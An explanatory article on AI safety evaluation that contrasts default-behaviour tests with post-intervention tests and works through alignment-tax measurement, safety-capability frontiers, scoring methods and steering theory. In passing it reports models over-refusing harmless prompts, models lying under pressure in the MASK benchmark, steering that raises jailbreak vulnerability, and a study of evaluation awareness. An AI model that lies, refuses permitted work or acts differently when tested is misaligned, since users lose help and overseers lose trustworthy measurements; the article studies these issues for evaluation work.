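# Measuring AI safety by what intervention can achieve, compared with default behaviour

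## What default tests and post-intervention tests measure

A safety test of a language model measures how often the model does something people do not want, such as explaining how to commit a crime, lying to a user or producing abusive text. Most tests measure default behaviour, which is what the model does as supplied, before the tester tries to make it safer. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts, a judge (usually a second language model) labels each response as safe or unsafe, and the score is the share of unsafe responses.

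Other tests begin with such a change, called an intervention. The tester adds an instruction, adjusts the model's internal activity or trains it further, then measures how far the unwanted behaviour falls and how much useful performance is lost, which is the intervention's capability cost. If the tester didn't measure this loss, the test would be trivial to pass, since a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer.

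Someone who plans to use a model without modifying it needs the default score. The post-intervention score is more useful to a developer who can still modify the model. The same models can rank differently on the two scores.

### Where a default comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but isn't yet trained to act as an assistant. In post-training, developers shape how the model responds by giving it example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding outputs they like and penalising ones they don't (reinforcement learning). They alternate training with testing until the results meet their specifications.

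By the time a model reaches an outside tester, its developer has usually repeated that loop several times. Post-training is itself a series of interventions, and the tester's "default" is the behaviour they produced.

OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, shows how much this matters. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve versions of the seven-billion-parameter model. "Instruct" versions answer directly, while "Think" versions write out their reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of final answers that a judge model labelled unsafe on two sets of harmful requests.

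| Version of OLMo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

All five versions start from the same base model, but their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench vary by a factor of 13. The final Instruct model did worse than its own earlier checkpoint on both sets, so more post-training did not always improve safety. One variant, which received general-purpose reinforcement learning without the earlier stages, had an unsafe rate of 55.7% on SORRY-Bench, well above the base model's.

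The Instruct and Think branches differ in both training data and objectives, so the gap between them is poor evidence about the effect of reasoning. The judge also scored only one response per prompt, and a different judge would give different absolute rates. Neither problem much weakens the basic point that a tester who downloaded only the base model would describe the pretraining run as very unsafe, while one who downloaded only the final Instruct model would describe the same run as fairly safe.

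A model tested "as supplied" can still have settings to choose from. Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, has a switch that turns written reasoning on or off without changing the weights (the numbers learned in training). When Latif and colleagues turned it on, the unsafe rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. The rate of the eight-billion-parameter model rose much less, from 18.3% to 20.0%. A report of a default score therefore needs to give the settings as well as the name of the model.

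### A default ranking of 32 models

A default ranking orders models by their unwanted behaviour before intervention. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues ranked 32 open models this way, using five collections of harmful prompts. The models came from thirteen families and had 3 to 235 billion parameters. The researchers used the developers' recommended sampling settings and did nothing to make the models safer before testing. A response counted as safe only if a judge found no harmful content in either the reasoning or the final answer, and the judge voted nine times on each.

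OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B ranked safest, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The least safe families were Seed-OSS, Mistral v0.3 and the models DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the outputs of its R1 system. For each collection, Li and colleagues took a model's highest unsafe rate across several adversarial conditions, then averaged these rates across collections, so the headline ranking reflects how badly a model can fail under pressure more than how it responds to an ordinary user.

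They suggest that the gaps between families reflect "varying institutional investments in safety research" and the maturity of each developer's training process. That seems plausible, and some of their comparisons support it. The models trained on R1's outputs were consistently less safe than the models DeepSeek had started from, which looks like an effect of later training.

But if the reading is right, the ranking partly reflects how much effort developers made. A model near the bottom might have received little attention, and a short instruction or a little further training might fix most of the problem. Or its developer might have tried hard and failed. The default score is the same in both cases, but the difference is most of what someone choosing a model to build on wants to know.

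Preparation can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and a default safety score can hide this. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured both compliance with harmful requests and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. On harmful prompts translated into many languages, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each complied with 0.4%, so a test that counted only harmful answers would have scored them equally. On matched harmless prompts, GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% and Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. Both figures probably overstate over-refusal, because human raters agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time. But both models received the same prompts, so mislabelling alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

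### Testing after an intervention

Writing an instruction takes the fewest resources of any intervention, and further training usually takes more than most. Activation steering falls in between. While the model runs, the tester adds a chosen vector to its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. This shifts behaviour without retraining. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) reviews cases in which similar methods changed models' truthfulness, refusals and tendency to flatter the user.

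The simplest way to report such a test is to give the rates before and after the intervention. *Chain of Risk* (2026) does this for steering in several reasoning models, and every steered model had a lower unsafe rate than its unsteered version. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of test. The researchers first gave models prompts that pressured them to say something false. They then asked about the same fact in neutral terms, to establish what each model took to be true, and counted a contradiction between the two answers as a lie. Among ten well-known models of the time, the default lying rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to lie more. The researchers attributed good scores to "design decisions and fine-tuning" rather than to raw ability, so these default rates also reflect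 how the models were prepared.

They then tried two interventions on two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger. A method that trains the model's internal representations towards those of an honest answer raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. The instruction therefore worked better on the smaller model, and the training worked better on the larger one. Because a post-intervention score depends on both the model and the interventions the tester allowed, a comparison between models is fair only if all of them get the same set.

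Ren and colleagues did not measure how much either intervention reduced capability, so the second question is only half answered. They also argued that defaults still matter, because writing special instructions is tiresome and models should be honest without them. This is a reasonable argument for products whose users will never write such instructions, but a weaker one for a developer choosing a starting point for further training.

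To put a number on capability cost, testers mostly use one of two measures. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers that someone can check, such as MMLU, which collects undergraduate-level exam questions, or GPQA, which has graduate-level questions in science. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

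$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it a quarter would have about 1.39. Lower is better. The loss is convenient for base models, which often handle exam instructions poorly but can always predict text.

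An intervention can also have harmful side effects that testers don't check for. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied steering that aims to reduce over-refusal. It did so, and the models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, so the steering would have passed the usual checks. But it also made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal.

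### The alignment tax as a number and as a curve

The alignment tax, or in some papers the safety tax, is the capability a model loses when it is made safer. Wiktionary traces the term, which is older than most of the measurements, to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The published version, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), uses the term more broadly, for the cost of insisting on AI systems that are aligned with human values. Some usage is still that broad. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developer time and extra computing power along with lost performance, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the difficulty of implementing a method.

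*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early study from Anthropic, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without a prompt placed before each task. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. On two programming tests, it made the smaller models worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, so the alignment tax was negative for those two. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt.

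They also measured toxic output. Toxicity rose steadily with model size without the prompt, but appeared to fall with size when they used it. The smallest model was therefore the least toxic by default, while the intervention reduced toxicity more in the larger models.

The following year OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback to produce InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the training lowered scores on benchmarks of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation, which the researchers called an alignment tax. When they mixed some of the original pretraining objective into the new training, most of the loss went away and people liked the outputs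 as much as before. The size of the tax therefore depended on the training method, even with the same base model and goal.

Jan Leike, who had co-led the InstructGPT work, separated three kinds of alignment tax that people had been lumping together. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) lists performance taxes (the model does worse at something), development taxes (staff, computing power and payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay before release). It also proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If the aligned model has to generate two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, it needs twice the computation, which is a tax of 100%. Only the performance tax counts as lost capability on a trade-off curve.

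Most papers have reported that tax as a single difference. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a general evaluation, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, describes this before-and-after comparison as the usual practice and argues for studying the whole trade-off instead.

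A single before-and-after difference records only one stopping point in training. A method can show a low tax because it is efficient, or because it barely changed the model. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, avoided this problem by tracking an open three-billion-parameter model throughout its training on human preferences. As its reward (a score for how well its answers match those preferences) rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. The same method on the same model would therefore have shown a gain in common-sense question answering if measured early in training, and a smaller gain or a loss if measured later.

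They went on to vary the settings of several methods and plotted reward against lost performance for each. One of the methods, model averaging, blends the weights from before and after training:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

Moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a series of models, from the starting model to the fully trained one, so the trade-off can be plotted as a curve instead of a single point. Across the settings tested, this blend gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives. Here $\theta_0$ had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the formula above starts from the pretrained model. Two papers can therefore report different taxes partly because they chose different "before" models, so the problem of defaults also arises here.

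A tester can use a curve to find the lowest attainable rate of unwanted behaviour at each level of capability loss, and to compare models at a level the tester would accept. Not every published curve can be used this way directly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimates a full frontier for a safety task from roughly a thousand base-model samples per prompt, but it plots reward against KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. That distance doesn't determine whether the model has lost abilities that matter, so it still has to be converted into a capability loss.

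## How a safety and capability frontier is built and scored

A trade-off curve can rank models only if the tester draws every model's curve by the same rules. Let $I$ be the intervention family, the set of interventions and strengths that the test allows for every model. For a model $m$ and an intervention $i$, let $U_m(i)$ be the rate of unwanted behaviour after the intervention. Let $C_m(i)$ be the capability cost, which is the model's default score on some capability measure minus its score after the intervention. The reachable frontier is

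$$F_m(c) = \min\{\,U_m(i) : i \in I,\ C_m(i) \le c\,\}.$$

$F_m(c)$ is the lowest rate of unwanted behaviour that any allowed intervention achieves while reducing capability by at most $c$. Raising $c$ only adds options, so the curve never rises. Every family of interventions includes doing nothing, which leaves capability unchanged, so $F_m(0)$ is never above the default rate. It can be below the default rate if an intervention reduces unwanted behaviour without reducing capability. The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested would be such an intervention for their largest models if capability were measured by the programming tests.

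Adding a new, better steering method to the family of methods can lower a model's frontier even if the model itself stays the same.

The table gives the lowest rate of unwanted behaviour for each of two invented models, A and B, at four levels of capability loss.

| Capability cost (points) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Model B | 20% | 9% | 4% | 2% |

A shows the behaviour half as often as B by default, but three times as often as B after an intervention that lowers the capability score by 4 points.

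### Measuring the points

A tester can produce a table like this in five steps:

1. Fix the behaviour measure, the intervention family and the amount of tuning before testing any model.
2. Run each intervention at a range of strengths on each model, and record both the unwanted behaviour and the capability cost.
3. Use one set of prompts to pick the best setting at each cost.
4. Measure the chosen settings again on prompts that played no part in the choice.
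5. Discard any setting that another one beats on both safety and cost.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, followed much of this procedure for methods that make a model work a given concept into its answers. For each of 500 concepts, they took ten instructions and generated responses at 14 steering strengths. They used half of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other half to score it. A judge model gave each response 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the harmonic mean of the three became the overall score. (A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low.)

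This gives one best strength per concept, whereas a frontier needs the best setting at every level of capability loss. The paper also plots the results for all the strengths tested. Stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the instruction, and one trained steering method, ReFT-r1, had the highest concept score at any given level of relevance. Five instructions are few for choosing among 14 strengths, although averaging over 500 concepts removes much of the noise from the final scores.

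The tester also has to choose settings by the behaviour the frontier measures. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports something close to a frontier score. For each of eleven models, it takes the result from whichever of a fixed set of three training methods led to the most success at a team task. Success rose by 10.3 points on average, and risky behaviour fell by 2.8 points, with an uncertainty interval from a fall of 22.2 to a rise of 16.1. These figures don't show how far the same methods would have cut risky behaviour if the researchers had selected for that.

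### Giving every model the same tuning

Tuning models equally means finding the best steering strength for each one rather than applying the same strength to all. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) used a validation set to find the best strength for each steering vector. For one method and one language-style concept, the best strength was 20 on Gemma-2-9B, 5 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 8 on Llama-3.1-8B. Fixing the strength at 8 would have suited Llama but probably understated how well Gemma can be steered.

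The choice of what to steer also matters. Sparse autoencoders are networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, which a tester can then turn up or down. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that steering with these features had a mean score of 0.165 out of 2, against 0.894 for prompting. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to match features to concepts, tried 20 strengths for each feature and chose among them by cross-validation. Feature steering then came close to a standard fine-tuning baseline, though prompting still beat it. Some of the improvement probably comes from an easier test, because the search also dropped features that looked hard to steer with. Still, the low ranking in *AxBench* seems to have partly reflected poor feature labels, as Wu and colleagues had suspected.

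Computing time is an imperfect measure of whether each model received equal effort. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for models of biomedical tables, gave each method the same time limit but notes that the searches were not equally exhaustive, because some models take longer per attempt or fail more often. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison in which two systems treated the time budget as a hard limit, while the researchers' own system did not strictly enforce it. The paper recommends reporting the time each system used. For a frontier test, the number of settings per model and the number of prompts per setting are probably more informative, with computing time reported alongside them.

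It is also hard to know when to stop searching. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared algorithms for control tasks, with up to 200 tuning trials each. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On discrete-control tasks, the ranking settled quickly while scores kept improving. So when scores stop improving, that is weak evidence that the ranking is stable. A tester can check this directly by comparing the order of models at half the tuning budget with the order at the full budget.

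### Why the best of many results looks too good

A limited search can miss the best setting, which makes a model look worse than its true frontier. Picking the lowest of many noisy results has the opposite effect.

Suppose that a tester tries 20 settings, that all of them have a true rate of 10%, and that each gets its own 200 prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points},$$

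and the lowest of the 20 results will be about 6% on average. The tester would report that tuning had removed two fifths of the unwanted behaviour when it had removed none. The bias shrinks if all settings share the same prompts, because their errors then tend to move together. It grows with the number of settings, so a model that gets a longer search also gets a more flattering score.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of scoring a winning prompt on the same questions used to select it. They used exam questions in maths and law, eleven open models and two prompt-search methods. The winning prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference score. For maths with random search, using it led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default in 23 of 44 cases. Not all of this is luck, since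 the reference gives the shortlisted prompts almost equal weight and would fall below the winner's score even if the winner really were the best. Testing on a fresh set of questions would separate the two effects.

One proposal is to judge the search procedure instead of the winning setting. For a tuning budget $B$, the target is the expected score on new tasks of the setting that a search with that budget returns. This is a sensible target for a measured frontier too, because nobody can search a large intervention family completely. To make better use of limited data, the proposed method splits the evaluation questions ten times, each time choosing a setting on one part and scoring it on the other, and averages the results.

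Selection bias does more damage to a ranking when it affects some models more than others. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small image and text models, covering eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. Choosing settings on the test data raised the average score of every architecture. Only 2 of the 40 entries in the rankings overtook a rival when every architecture had this advantage, compared with 18 when only one architecture in each comparison had it.

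The search was random and covered only 30 settings per run, so a more determined search could do worse. Even a bias that affected every model equally would be a problem for a safety test, because some of its conclusions depend on absolute rates. If the question is whether a model can get below 5%, a bias that lowers every model's measured rate by 2 points can easily change the answer.

### Discarding and mixing settings

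One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both capability and unwanted behaviour, and better on at least one. *A Box Decomposition Algorithm to Compute the Hypervolume Indicator* (2015) gives the same definition for any number of objectives. Dominated settings can't be on the frontier, so the tester drops them.

*SafeRI* (2026) reports scores for several ways of making Qwen3.5-9B safer, including the SafeRI method, which intervenes only on selected tokens. Higher is better in both columns.

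| Setting | Safety | General capability | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86.56 | 67.85 | none |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 | none |
| Always-on LoRA | 89.41 | 60.44 | none |
| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 | SafeRI, LoRA |
| SafeProbing | 88.07 | 57.23 | SafeRI, LoRA |
| DTR | 86.14 | 66.11 | unmodified, SafeRI |
| IMMUNE | 82.32 | 61.90 | unmodified, SafeRI |

The unmodified model, SafeRI and LoRA are on the frontier. DTR and IMMUNE are not, because they scored worse than the unmodified model on both safety and capability. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, scored 0.53 points higher than SafeRI on safety but 7.2 points lower on capability. Few people would accept that trade, but LoRA stays on the frontier because SafeRI does not beat it on both scores.

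Settings are often dominated because the intervention is too strong. In *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a method for making a small Qwen model follow instructions worked best at a strength of about 10 to 15. Beyond that, both response quality and instruction following got worse. In other cases, few settings are dominated. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that its training configurations fell roughly along a single line, with safer ones being less helpful, and none clearly improved both.

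A tester can fill the gaps between the surviving points by mixing settings at random. If each request gets setting 1 with probability $p$ and setting 2 otherwise, the average results are

$$U = pU_1 + (1-p)U_2, \qquad C = pC_1 + (1-p)C_2.$$

Varying $p$ from 0 to 1 therefore reaches every point on the straight line between the two settings. For model B, sending one request in five to the 1-point setting and the rest to the 2-point setting gives a rate of $0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5\%$ with a loss of 1.8 points. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the same coin-flip argument for classifier error rates.

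With more than two settings, mixing can reach any point in the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) compared models by the edge of this hull, partly because the edge depends less on how densely the experimenters had sampled. Mixing can also make an undominated setting redundant. Suppose model A had a setting that lowered capability by 3 points and left 6.8% unwanted behaviour. Neither of the neighbouring settings in the table dominates it, but an equal mix of them lowers capability by the same amount and leaves 6.5%.

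Random mixing differs from the model averaging that Lin and colleagues used. Averaging weights creates a new model, whose behaviour need not lie on the line between the originals.

The straight line holds only for averages. Suppose an attacker's prompt always works on one setting and never on the other, and 20% of requests go to the vulnerable setting. The average success rate is 20%. If the attacker can send the prompt ten times, with the setting drawn again each time, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Measures that take the worst of several conditions can depart from the line in the other direction. If one setting fails on 20% of role-play prompts and no translated ones, and the other fails on 20% of translated prompts and no role-play ones, each has a worst rate of 20%, but an equal mix has a worst rate of 10%. A tester who reports worst cases therefore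 has to measure the mixture itself.

### Three ways to score a curve

The frontier ranking uses the rate at a fixed cost, $F_m(c)$. With mixing allowed, A wins at costs of 0 and 1 and B wins at 2 and 4. Between 1 and 2 points, A's rate falls by 1 percentage point and B's falls by 5, so the curves cross where

$$8 - (c-1) = 9 - 5(c-1),$$

which gives $c = 1.25$ and a rate of 7.75% for both. A tester who allowed 1 point of cost would recommend A, and one who allowed 1.5 would recommend B.

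*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested steering on eleven groups of layers at three strengths. It kept the setting that changed behaviour most, provided that accuracy on 200 questions stayed within 5 points of the unsteered 74.8%. One steering vector cut the rate of a marker in the model's answers from 98.2% to 76.0% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, to 73.5%. Another cut the rate to 77.0% and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, to 70.5%. Both passed, although the first reduced the marker more and lost less accuracy. With 200 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 3 points, so a 5-point cap will also let through some settings whose measured accuracy loss is small only by chance.

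Comparing methods at the same loss of general performance can overturn their ranking. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) studied ways of removing particular knowledge from a model. They blended each modified model's weights with the original's, using as much of the modified model as they could while keeping a set share of the original's performance on everything else. Before this adjustment, gradient ascent seemed to remove the target text almost entirely, but it had also wrecked the rest of the model. In one test on Llama-2-7B, the original model scored 0.77 on a measure of how much target text it could reproduce. After the adjustment, the score was 0.70 with gradient ascent and 0.10 with a rival method.

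The evaluator still has to choose how much performance loss to allow. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) allowed a 10% loss for one model and 5% for another, which is fine for comparing methods on the same model but would be unfair between models. *GRU* (2025) reports results at three levels, keeping 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance. Using several levels is safer than using one, since in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) competing methods were nearly indistinguishable at low strengths and differed clearly in retained performance only towards the strong end of the sweep.

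A developer with a safety requirement may prefer to measure the smallest capability loss needed to reach a target rate. For a target of 5%, B loses 1.8 points. A does not reach the target, since its lowest measured rate is 6%. The tester should report this as "not reached" and list the strengths tried, because a stronger intervention might still reach the target. The score also can't be averaged over many models without inventing a value for those that missed the target.

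The area under the curve avoids choosing a single cost or target. Dividing it by the width of the cost range gives the average height. From 0 to 4 points, with straight lines between the settings, the averages are

$$\bar F_A = \frac{9 + 7.5 + 13}{4} \approx 7.4, \qquad \bar F_B = \frac{14.5 + 6.5 + 6}{4} = 6.75.$$

B wins only because the range extends so far. If the range stopped at 2 points, A would win by 8.25 to 10.5, and if it stopped at about 3.35 points, the two would tie. B's win also depends on mixing. Without mixing, each curve is a staircase that stays flat until the next setting is allowed, and A wins over the original range with an average of 8.0 to B's 9.25.

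Area has a close relative in hypervolume, a standard score in multi-objective optimisation. *Good Enough is Better* (2025), a paper on alloy design, describes how to compute it: draw a box from each undominated point to a chosen bad reference point, and measure the region that the boxes cover together. For two objectives and a reference point at cost $c_{\max}$ and rate $u_{\max}$, with every measured point inside those limits, this is

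$$HV = c_{\max}\,(u_{\max} - \bar F),$$

where $\bar F$ is the average height of the staircase. A lower curve therefore has a larger hypervolume. *R2 v2* (2024) explains its main attraction, which is that adding a useful new point always raises the score. It also warns that the reference point can bias the result. With the reference at 4 points and 20%, A scores 48 and B scores 43. Moving it to 10% makes B's poor default irrelevant, and the scores become 8 for A and 13 for B.

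Hypervolumes are hard to interpret on their own. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, varied the weight on helpfulness and harmlessness for Alpaca-7B and reported a hypervolume of 261 for their method, against 103 to 114 for three others. This is good evidence that their curve was better overall, but the ratio depends on the reference point and is a poor guide to how many harmful answers a user would see. *MoMHa* (2026) added token use as a third objective and calculated how much volume each of 15 set-ups contributed alone. Only four contributed a non-trivial amount. This calculation is useful for seeing which options a developer could drop.

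A seemingly simpler score divides side effects by the improvement achieved. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) uses this kind of ratio to measure how training a model towards one value shifts its other values. The ratio helps to compare interventions of different strengths on one model, but it can mislead when comparing different models. When each model loses 1 point of capability, A loses 0.5 points for each percentage point of improvement and B loses only 0.09. B looks far more efficient because it had more to fix, but its rate of unsafe behaviour is still higher than A's.

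### Capability cost and capability floors

All of these scores measure capability loss relative to each model's own default. Suppose model A starts with a capability score of 80 and model B with 75. A user who needs at least 78 can't use B, even unmodified. An intervention can bring A's rate of unwanted behaviour to 7% while lowering its capability score by 2 points, to 78.

If $K_m$ is the model's default capability, the lowest rate it can reach while keeping a capability of at least $k$ is

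$$G_m(k) = F_m(K_m - k), \qquad \text{for } k \le K_m.$$

With a capability floor of 74, B can lose only 1 point and reach a rate of 9%, while A can use its strongest measured setting and reach 6%. B becomes the better choice only when the floor drops below 73.4, the capability at which B's rate reaches 6%. If A and B are instead compared by how much capability each loses from its own starting level, B overtakes A sooner, at a loss of 1.25 points.

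A researcher comparing how well models respond to intervention should use the relative loss of capability, because a model doesn't score better on it simply for starting out more capable. Someone choosing a model for a job with a minimum standard should first exclude anything below that standard, then compare the rates of what remains.

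## What theory predicts about the shape of the curve

Two papers derive the shape of the trade-off from assumptions about how a model represents its answers. One, on steering, implies that the first reductions in unwanted behaviour lower capability only slightly. In the other, which covers any small intervention, the whole curve depends on one angle.

### Steering: linear gains and quadratic losses

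*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) starts from the last step of a language model's computation. By that point the model has turned the prompt into a vector. It compares this vector with a stored vector for each possible token and gives better matches more probability. Steering the earlier layers with strength $r$ shifts the final vector, which changes how well each token matches.

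Their alignment score $S$ is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. This makes $S = 1 - 2U$, where $U$ is again the rate of unwanted behaviour. If $S_0$ is the default score, then

$$S(r) \ge \tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{artanh} S_0\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ converts steering strength into the size of the final shift, and $\Delta$ is the margin by which the shift favours any aligned answer over any misaligned one. (The theorem as printed lacks the factor of ½, but the proof includes it. It changes the speed of the improvement and leaves the shape alone.)

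The bound is easier to read in terms of odds:

$$\frac{U(r)}{1-U(r)} \le e^{-\Delta\lambda r}\,\frac{U_0}{1-U_0}.$$

Steering with strength $r$ raises the matching score of every aligned answer, relative to every misaligned one, by at least $\Delta\lambda r$. The model exponentiates these scores to get probabilities, so the odds of a misaligned answer fall by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta\lambda r}$. For small $r$, this lowers $U$ by about $\Delta\lambda\,U_0(1-U_0)\,r$, which is linear in $r$.

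Helpfulness is the probability $P$ of giving the correct answer to a question that has nothing to do with the steered behaviour. With a default value of $P_0$, the bound is

$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\eta\,\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\nu^2 r^2\right)},$$

where $\nu$ measures how much noise steering adds to the scores of the likely answers, and $\eta$, which is at most one half, reflects approximations in the proof. Near $r = 0$ this bound falls with the square of the strength.

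The average loss grows as $r^2$, at least on questions that the model usually gets right, because the linear effects on individual questions cancel out. There is no particular reason for a vector that makes a model less racist to favour the right answer to a genetics question, so it helps on some questions and hurts on others, and its effect on any single question can be linear in $r$.

If the gain is about $gr$ and the cost about $hr^2$ for some constants $g$ and $h$, then eliminating $r$ gives

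$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{g}{\sqrt{h}}\,\sqrt{\text{cost}}.$$

So if a 10-point reduction in unwanted behaviour lowers capability by one point, a 5-point reduction lowers it by a quarter of a point, and a 20-point reduction lowers it by four points.

### How well the steering result holds up

The theorems rest on three assumptions:

1. The final vector shifts in proportion to the steering strength.
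2. The direction of the shift separates every aligned answer from every misaligned one by at least the margin $\Delta$.
3. On unrelated questions, the shift has a random effect on the likeliest answers.

Wolf and colleagues checked all three on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. The shift was close to proportional at moderate strengths. On exam questions, they looked at the ten most likely tokens, which held over 90% of the probability. Steering changed these tokens' scores, relative to the correct token's score, by roughly normally distributed amounts whose spread grew in proportion to $r$.

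The evidence for the second assumption is weaker. The theorem depends on the smallest gap between the two groups of answers, but the paper measures the distance between the groups' averages. It also sorts tokens into "good" and "bad" by which ones the model favoured with and without steering, so some separation was almost guaranteed. This method puts $\Delta\lambda$ at 0.1 to 0.4, while fitting the theorem's curve to the models' behaviour gives 0.5 to 3. The paper also proves a weaker version of the theorem that allows some misclassified answers, but it holds only up to a certain steering strength.

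The main experiment used steering vectors made from 128 pairs of contrasting statements. The pretrained model was steered towards refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements, and the chat model was steered in the opposite direction. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the alignment score, with fairly small losses on MMLU questions in law, genetics and computer science. Coding performance also peaked near zero strength. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

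The fitted curves look right, but each fit had a free parameter. For harmful instructions, the model also always picked its likeliest token. Under that rule, the theory predicts that the model switches abruptly from complying with each instruction to refusing it at some strength. The smooth curve comes from averaging over 100 instructions for which the switch happens at different strengths, so it is only weak evidence for the hyperbolic tangent.

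The square-root rule is a heuristic because it treats two bounds as equalities. One theorem guarantees a minimum gain in alignment and the other a minimum loss of helpfulness, so the true curve could be better or worse than the rule predicts. The theorems also describe only one vector at varying strengths, whereas a frontier would have to include the best of all the allowed interventions.

The helpfulness bound is also loose at the strengths where the rule depends on it. At $r = 0$ it lies above the model's actual helpfulness. Since $\eta$ is at most one half, the bound can't fall below the default until $r$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}/\nu$. Wolf and colleagues fitted values of $\nu$ between 0.33 and 0.66, which puts that point at a strength of at least 2.1 to 4.3. The theorem may therefore not guarantee any loss at 2.5, the strength that reversed the alignment scores. It also holds only with probability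 $1 - 2/T$, where $T$ is the number of likely answers. For a question with four options, that probability is one half. The case for a quadratic loss near zero rests mostly on the cancellation argument and the measurements.

### Models that start on a flat stretch

How much a weak intervention reduces unwanted behaviour also depends on the default rate, $U_0$. The initial slope, $\Delta\lambda\,U_0(1-U_0)$, is greatest when $U_0$ is 50% and close to zero when $U_0$ is near 100%. The table assumes that each unit of strength divides the odds of unwanted behaviour by $e$ (about 2.7), and that cost grows with the square of the strength.

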